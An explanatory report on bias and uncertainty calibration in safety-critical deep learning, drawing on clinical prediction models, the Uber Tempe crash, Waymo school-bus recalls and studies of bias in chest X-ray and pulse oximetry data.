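# Bias control and reliable uncertainty reporting in deep learning for medicine, transport and robotics

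## What does it mean for a model to be biased, or to know how sure it is?

A deep neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. A training procedure works out these numbers from examples. In 2012 a network named AlexNet sorted photographs into categories far more accurately than any earlier method, and engineers have since built deep networks into medical imaging software, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can injure or kill people. Besides being accurate on average, a network in such a system should work about as well for one group of people as for another, and the confidence it reports should match how often it is right.

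### Learning from labelled examples

Most networks that read scans or detect pedestrians are trained by supervised learning. Developers pair each input with a label, the answer they want the network to give, such as "pedestrian" for a street photograph or "malignant" for a scan. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random, so its first outputs are useless. The training procedure feeds in a batch of examples and uses a formula, the loss, to measure how far the outputs are from the labels. It then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves them all a little. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs match most of the labels. Developers then test the network on examples they held back, to see whether it has learned something general or only fitted its training set.

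Engineers specify what an ordinary component must do before they build it. They cannot do this for a network that finds cars in images, because nobody can define a car in terms of pixel values. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore describes the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples. Such a specification always has gaps, since no data set holds every possible combination of camera image and laser reading. Safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, that is, that an input between known examples should get an output between their labels. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) explains that this assumption is hard to rely on because an image can have a million dimensions, and training examples fill that space so thinly that engineers can hardly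 tell whether a new input lies between the old ones or beyond them.

Accidental patterns and labeling errors in the data also become part of the specification. The National Academies mention a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a cyclist, the network learns that the image contains no cyclist.

### From score to decision

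For a yes-or-no question, the network's last step produces a score between 0 and 1, which people usually read as a probability. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive and triggers an action such as a referral, an operation or braking.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. ADNEX is a conventional statistical model, but the arithmetic is the same for a deep network. Researchers tested it on 894 women, using the commonly recommended threshold of 10%.

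| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| All | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. A surgeon seeing a flagged patient instead needs to know the share of flagged women who have cancer, which is 414 of 578, or 72%.

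A threshold of 10% reflects the judgement that missing a cancer is harmful enough to justify up to nine women with benign tumours having the more extensive operation for each woman who needs it. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Raising the threshold spares some women unnecessary surgery but misses more cancers. The model's properties can't determine the right threshold, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that it be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds.

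The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. The women in the table form 434 times 460 such pairs, nearly 200,000, and ADNEX ranked about 91% of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.91. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model ranks no better than chance.

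A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out true. Calibration can't be checked from the table alone, which leaves out the scores, but the sum of the scores gives a rough check. The 894 stated probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, an average risk of 39%, but 434 women (49%) had cancer. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these patients, and when the researchers sorted the women by score, they found the same at almost every level. This error matters near the threshold, where a woman whose real risk is 12% may get a score of 9% and therefore the smaller operation.

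Van Calster and colleagues show that AUROC can stay high even when a model's probabilities are badly wrong. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.91, but no woman then reaches the 10% threshold and sensitivity drops to zero. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), therefore recommends that developers report AUROC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical benefit and a plot of the scores for each outcome.

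### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in the same direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single result but averages out. ADNEX's low probabilities are a bias in this sense, regardless of who the patient is.

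In the social sense, bias concerns differences between people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes that the word has many definitions. Its *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. For a safety-critical model, this means a systematic difference between groups in how well the model works or how much harm it does.

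Some invented examples show the difference between statistical and social bias. A scan reader that measures every tumour as two millimetres too small is statistically biased, but it treats all patients alike. If it instead misses more tumours in old patients than in young ones, it is socially biased. A car's camera system would be statistically biased if it placed every pedestrian half a metre too far away, and socially biased if it detected adults at 60 metres but children only at 40. A robot arm would be statistically biased if its gripper always closed a centimetre to the left of its target, and socially biased if, when taking cups from people's hands, it fumbled more often with hands that were small or trembling.

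A good overall figure can completely hide social bias. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 434 women with cancer in the table belonged to one subgroup, a set of people who share a trait such as an age band, and that 15 of the model's 20 misses were in that subgroup. Sensitivity would be 70% in the subgroup and 99% among everyone else. Overall sensitivity would still be 95%, so researchers would find the gap only by counting the subgroup separately.

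These differences can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Schwartz and colleagues trace them to unrepresentative samples, institutional routines that favour some groups, and errors in human judgement, and they argue that the statistical view alone does not capture the risks.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A calibrated score already expresses some uncertainty, since 0.5 means that the case could go either way. The score itself can also be uncertain, as Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) illustrate in *Second opinion needed*. They drew 1,000 random resamplings of a heart disease data set, fitted a simple model to each, and compared the risks these models predicted for two patients. The average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across models was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A doctor has reason to order more tests for the patient with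 the more variable prediction before acting on it.

Researchers usually sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce.

If a patient moves during a scan, the edge of a tumour may blur. The uncertainty about that edge is aleatoric, because more training scans would not restore it. Kompa and colleagues give the contrasting case of a patient whose organs are mirror-reversed. The image may be perfectly sharp, but a network trained only on the usual layout has not been trained to interpret it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. On the street, uncertainty about what is behind a parked van is aleatoric, because the camera cannot see it however well the network is trained. If a new type of vehicle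 is in plain view, the uncertainty is epistemic. When a robot reaches for a drinking glass, glare that garbles the depth reading causes aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot's gripper has a different shape from the one used in training, the uncertainty about whether the grasp will hold is mostly epistemic.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. The National Academies advise splitting a network's error rate this way during development. If accuracy is still rising as developers add training data, collecting more will help. Otherwise, they should look for better sensors or more careful labelling.

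The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on what can be changed. A second scan with the patient lying still would clear up the blur, for example, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that extra measurements can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that "reducible" has a definite meaning only once someone states whether the data, the measured features or the model may change.

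*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither half of the usual scheme. In the paper's construction, the answer depends entirely on one unknown fact with two equally likely values, and ordinary data do not show which value is correct. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, because there is no noise, yet any amount of further data of the same kind leaves it at log 2, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A single observation of a different kind removes it. A rough parallel is a hospital that might be storing all its images mirrored. Thousands more routine images might not reveal whether it is, but one image with a metal marker on the patient's right side would. For developers, this means that collecting more data will not always resolve a model's uncertainty.

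A network can also express uncertainty as a range or a set instead of a single probability, such as an interval for a tumour's volume or a set of places where a pedestrian could be heading. Calibration applies to these outputs too. The National Academies note that if a system gives a 99% probability that its set contains the pedestrian's true destination, the set must contain it 99% of the time. Producing such figures, and judging how far to trust them, is harder than defining calibration.

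### When the world differs from the training data

All the figures so far describe a model on a particular population. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training set had too few examples of some intended conditions, as when a network that learned stop signs in good weather has to recognise them in snow. It can also arise because developers trained the model in simulation, where dangerous scenes are easy to produce but never quite lifelike. The mix of cases can change too, as when a model from a university hospital moves to a hospital for veterans or a rural one. Different equipment can have the same effect, and the National Academies cite studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines. They also describe a drone controller that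 beat a human racing champion, then lost easily to human pilots after the organisers altered the course slightly.

A shift can do harm even when the model recognises the disease as well as before. If ADNEX were used in a clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as in the table, then among 1,000 women it would flag 95 of the 100 with cancer and about 321 of the 900 without. Only 23% of the flagged women would have cancer, compared with 72% in the original study. Kompa and colleagues call it label shift when the frequency of the outcome changes but cases of each type look the same as before. AUROC would not change, but calibration would worsen because a score that was right in the first clinic would be too high in the second.

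### Who acts on the output, and who bears the error

Some models provide information for a person's decision, while others control a machine directly. When a network marks a suspicious patch on a scan, a radiologist looks at the mark and decides what to do. A network that steers a driverless vehicle moves it without anyone's approval. Many systems fall in between. On the driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver must stay ready to take control. According to the National Academies, developers of surgical robots usually seek safety in designs that encourage or require an expert's supervision.

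The difference determines how a model's uncertainty can be used. A model that advises can abstain, or withhold an answer, and leave the case to a person. Sicking and colleagues give the example of requiring a model to be 99.5% certain before it outlines the structures in a CT scan. A car at speed cannot abstain, because continuing on its course is also a decision, so it has to adjust how it drives when it is uncertain. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, approach for a better view, and give the object a wide margin if it looks capable of moving.

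The person who uses a system is often not the person it can hurt. Users, such as doctors and drivers, see the output, or at least a warning light, and can learn over months when to doubt it. Exposed people, such as patients and pedestrians, bear the consequences of an error and usually never see the output. The National Academies count harm to both groups in their definition of safety. The roles can overlap, since a driver can die in the same crash as a pedestrian. But an uncertainty display on the dashboard protects the pedestrian only if the driver or the car responds to it in time. Similarly, a factory worker whom a robot mistakes for an object to be moved has no screen to consult and perhaps a second to step aside.

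## Why are bias control and reliable uncertainty treated as safety requirements?

Engineers make something a safety requirement when people can get hurt without it. A network that steers a car must be accurate, but its accuracy must also be similar across groups, and it must report its confidence reliably. Higher overall accuracy means fewer mistakes, but safety also depends on whether the remaining mistakes injure someone.

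### How a wrong output hurts someone

A model's errors can become a safety problem when people or machines act on its output. A photo app that labels a cyclist as a tree does no damage because nobody acts on the label, but a car's software may brake or steer within a fraction of a second because of the same mistake. A surgeon may also choose a smaller operation because the ADNEX model estimates a low risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

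An average can hide that a new system has made one group less safe than before. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, 90 of them sighted and 10 blind, and that two driverless systems would each cut the total to 17, an 83% reduction. The first system injures 9 sighted and 8 blind pedestrians, so both groups are safer than before. The second injures 5 sighted and 12 blind pedestrians, so blind pedestrians are in more danger than they were with human drivers.

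This kind of mistake is harder to escape when hospitals use copies of the same network. Doctors have different weaknesses, so a patient whom one doctor misdiagnoses may be diagnosed correctly by another. Copies of a network have the same weights, so a second hospital running the software on the same patient data would get the same wrong result.

Someone could still catch a model's mistake if something, such as a score of 0.5, prompted them to look. But a wrong score of 0.99 looks the same as a right one, and a wrong score of 0.01 usually produces no message. Hospitals had this problem with a model that the records company Epic sold to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.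 Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, and the model gave no alert in 67% of those cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. In the cases it missed, the model gave staff no prompt to check the patient again. The model was a simpler statistical one, not a deep network, but a missed alert has the same effect with both. Epic overhauled it in 2022.

The two requirements also depend on each other. If a network that reads scans marks 1,000 findings as 90% certain and 900 turn out to be correct, its calibration looks perfect. But if 900 of the 1,000 findings come from younger patients, and 93% of those are correct, then only 63 of the 100 findings from older patients are correct. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would leave the 37 errors among them unreviewed. Confidence therefore has to be reliable within groups as well as on average. Bias control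 also depends on reliable uncertainty, because developers can compare only the groups they have thought of and have enough cases to measure. Anyone else depends on the network's confidence falling when an input is unfamiliar, and on a person or machine responding when it does.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's outputs second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

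The car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software assigned each detected object a category, with "other" for unknown objects, and predicted the object's path from its category and earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
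| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking withheld for one second |
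| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system worked worse for these people, as a biased system would, although they are grouped by where they walk rather than by a personal trait. Uber had not adequately managed this risk.

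The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and they appeared while the car still had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. At that speed it needed only about 40 metres to stop, even within the software's own braking limits. But the software replaced each label with the next and had no step that made the car more cautious when successive labels disagreed.

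Unreliable detection also led Uber to add the one-second hold on braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the hold began. After the hold, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The car gave her no sign of trouble until the last fifth of a second, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's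 poor risk assessment and its weak measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a simpler system, might have prevented the death, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

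### School buses in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

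According to the report, all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. A single human driver's misjudgement doesn't spread to other drivers in this way. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably passed other buses before the incident that prompted the inquiry. Shared software can also make repairs faster. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

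The repair does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street.

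In another Austin incident, the car's uncertainty reached someone who could act on it, which did not happen in Tempe. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The assistant's wrong answer shows that a system that reports uncertainty still needs a person or a fallback that handles it correctly.

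A Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street with children about at drop-off time, which cannot be determined from an average over all streets and hours.

### The case against waiting

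A critic could accept all of this and still object to making bias control and reliable uncertainty conditions of release. Human drivers have blind spots and lapses of attention too, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If a driverless car is safer than the average driver, each year spent perfecting it means deaths that it could have prevented, including deaths in the groups that the extra testing is meant to protect.

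*The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, quantifies this argument. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the report's 500 scenarios. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

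These results depend on the assumption that the cars start out safer than people and keep improving. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. She thought the right moment for release was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

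In 2017, a self-driving car safer than a human driver was hypothetical. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For injuries of any severity, the reduction is 82%, but it varies with the type of crash.

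| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's researchers described the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. That study found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The institute counted crashes serious enough for a police report, with or without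 injuries, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's.

The comparison is imperfect because Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and has to estimate how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. Its cities also get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider the data limited because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. These limitations do not seem large enough to explain a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Medicine also has evidence of average benefit, such as the Swedish randomised trial in which AI-supported mammography found more cancers without more false alarms.

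### What an average can show about a group

If the total number of crashes is low enough, large groups must be safer too. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected with human drivers. Leaving chance aside, even if all seven had involved children, children would still be safer as long as more than seven of the 93 expected crashes (about 7.5%) would have involved them.

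The total is much less informative about smaller groups. If wheelchair users accounted for 1% of pedestrian injuries, human drivers would be expected to injure about one of them over the same distance. Even a record of zero injuries for Waymo's cars would be weak evidence, because chance alone produces zero about 5% of the time when the true average is three. Wheelchair users could therefore face three times the risk they face from human drivers without a single injury in the data. To show with the usual 95% confidence that their risk was no higher than with human drivers, the fleet would have to cover more than 800 million miles without injuring any of them.

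Waymo reports its results by city and type of crash, and they vary widely around the average. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco but by 65% in Los Angeles. A comparison by pedestrians' age or skin tone would need to account for how often human drivers encounter people in each group without hitting them. Waymo says a lack of data on human driving already prevents finer adjustments, such as one for time of day. Studies of pedestrian detectors avoid this problem by counting missed people in labelled images, although a missed detection does not always lead to a crash.

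The argument from average benefit is strongest against a demand for equal performance before release. If a system cuts one group's injuries by 95% and another's by 50%, holding it back harms both. The argument is much weaker when a group ends up worse off, as blind pedestrians do with the second imaginary system. Whether to release that system anyway depends on whether one cares only about the total number of injuries or thinks it wrong to make a few people less safe for the benefit of many. Crash statistics cannot settle that moral disagreement, but both sides need separate figures for each group to find out whether a system makes any group less safe.

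The two requirements also do not always mean delay. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to NHTSA, the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had no repair ready, so it restricted freeway driving. This narrowed the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. Developers can do the same when they find that a network is unreliable at night or in heavy rain. A weakness that affects a group of people, such as children, is harder to handle this way. A car can avoid school streets at drop-off time or drive along them very slowly, but it cannot avoid every place where it might meet a child.

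## Where does bias in medical models come from, and how large is it?

Medicine has better evidence on unequal performance than road traffic does, because hospital records usually give a patient's age and sex, and sometimes race and insurance, so researchers can run a model on thousands of stored images and count its errors in each group. They have found many gaps this way, some large, but they disagree about the causes. Developers need to know the cause of a gap because collecting more data, correcting the labels and moving the decision threshold each work against only some causes.

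### Too few examples of some people

When a group is rare in the training data, a network has few examples of that group to learn from. Many researchers train models on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 370,000 chest X-rays. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 68% of the MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race show White patients, 3% Asian patients and 0.3% Native patients. Only 2% of all the images show people under 20. Having few images of a group also makes it harder to test how well a model works for that group.

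Medical models can perform poorly for groups of patients that hospitals do not record. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven clusters by appearance. In the six clusters that contained cancers, an ordinary network's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. Part of this range probably comes from the sorting, since lesions that look alike are harder to rank. But because the clusters matched patients' age and sex only loosely, a hospital that compared results only by age and sex could overlook the patients for whom the model did little better than chance.

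### Labels and targets that carry past treatment

A label records what someone concluded about a patient, which may be wrong. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, more of that group's ill patients are labelled healthy in the training set, and the network learns to repeat the error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that chest X-ray labels may contain such errors, because doctors are known to underdiagnose some groups, such as Black patients with chronic lung disease.

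Doctors' biases can enter medical records through the way they treat pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on human doctors. In one emergency department study, women and men had similar pain scores, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. In another study, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A network trained on these doctors' prescriptions would learn the differences in treatment as if they were medical knowledge.

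X-ray data sets have a further source of error, because software usually extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point to a comparison of these labels with radiologists' own annotations for part of CheXpert, another large public collection. The "no finding" label, which marks an X-ray as free of disease, had an F1-score of only 0.76. (The score combines missed and wrongly added labels, and 1 is perfect.)

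A model can be biased even when its labels are accurate, if those labels measure the wrong thing. In a well-known case, US health systems chose patients for extra help using a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients, so the algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for them. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More data of the same kind would not have removed the bias, because the recorded costs were already accurate.

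### Instruments that read some people wrongly

Measurement errors can bias a model's inputs. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients for use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with laboratory measurements of arterial blood, and they measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity.

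Oximeter readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. This difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or less, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of measurements on lighter skin and in 8% to 62% on darker skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on darker skin. The patients were all on ventilators, so the rates may differ at home, and the researchers did not assess the more expensive monitors that hospitals use.

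These errors can carry over into models that use oximeter readings. In *Bias in vital signs?*, researchers trained models to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. The AUROC was 0.72 with oxygen readings from pulse oximeters and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line, so the oximeters added information about ethnicity. The review *Transforming sepsis management* cites evidence that oximeter errors also affect models that predict sepsis.

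Software that cleans up noisy scans could also introduce errors, and the FDA has cleared more than 80 devices that do this with AI. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much the performance of diagnostic networks differed between groups on the original images, using the gap in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever was larger. The average gap was 5 percentage points by sex, 7 by race and 17 by age. Using cleaned-up images typically widened the gap by sex by about a quarter, or roughly one point, and had little effect on the gaps by race and age, so most of the bias was already in the diagnostic networks.

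### Networks that can infer race

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They did almost as well with a ninth of the image, and still beat chance when the researchers shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and from disease labels no more than 0.61. The researchers could not find which image features the networks used.

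A network that can infer race doesn't necessarily treat anyone worse. But suppose a training set contains fewer "pneumonia" labels for one group, either because the disease is rarer in that group or because doctors have overlooked it. Training adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to the labels, so it may learn to give lower scores to all images that resemble that group's. Engineers call it a shortcut when a network uses a pattern that correlates with the answer instead of signs of the disease.

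How well networks can predict race depends on the kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and the race predictions did not transfer well to another hospital. These predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others. Something similar may contribute to the X-ray results, since Gichoya and colleagues could not rule out that their networks combined many weak clues.

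### One threshold for everyone

Two groups can have different error rates even when a model ranks patients equally well in both. Suppose a network scores X-rays for a disease. In group A, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill patients. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher. The hospital flags anyone with a score above 1.

In group A, the threshold lies one standard deviation below the average ill patient's score and one above the average healthy patient's. Scores are normally distributed, so sensitivity is 84% and the false positive rate is 16%. In group B, the average ill patient scores 2.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so sensitivity is 93%. The average healthy patient scores 0.5, which is half a standard deviation below the threshold, so the false positive rate is 31%.

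AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. The score of a random ill patient minus that of a random healthy one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 92% of the time. Adding 0.5 to both scores doesn't change the difference. The table assumes that each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |
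| Ill patients missed | 16 | 7 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 143 | 278 |

The network misses more than twice as many ill patients in group A as in group B, but nearly twice as many healthy patients in group B face follow-up tests they don't need. Which group the system harms more depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary test.

The higher scores in group B could be a mistake, such as the effect of a biased instrument, or they could be right. With these distributions, a score that is 0.5 higher multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7. If 10% of group A and 23% of group B were ill, any given score would mean the same probability of disease in both groups. The network would then be perfectly calibrated for everyone, but would still flag twice the share of healthy people in group B as in group A. If the disease were equally common in both groups, the scores would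 overstate the risk in group B or understate it in group A. Error rates alone can't show which is the case.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The ambiguity is central to a dispute about chest X-rays. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with some disease whom the network labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide who sees a doctor first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

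In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three X-ray collections for which the study had data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often more common still among patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Women and younger patients were also underdiagnosed more often in CheXpert and in all three collections combined. In the third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, underdiagnosis was most common among men and patients over 80, but the figure for patients over 80 was based on only 37 X-rays.

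The groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis, meaning the networks wrongly reported disease in fewer of their healthy members. The researchers took this as evidence of selective bias, since a network that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. But a shift in a group's scores under a shared threshold also produces more of one error and fewer of the other, as in the example above. The differences between groups also depended on the measure used. Among patients whom the networks labelled "no finding", a smaller share of women than of men were actually ill, and a smaller share of the young than of the old.

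Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the experiment could not establish algorithmic underdiagnosis because the groups differed in their mix of patients, in how common disease was, and possibly in how often doctors had mislabelled them. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A network that learned this difference would give "no finding" more readily to younger women, and with a single threshold for all groups it would miss more disease in those women.

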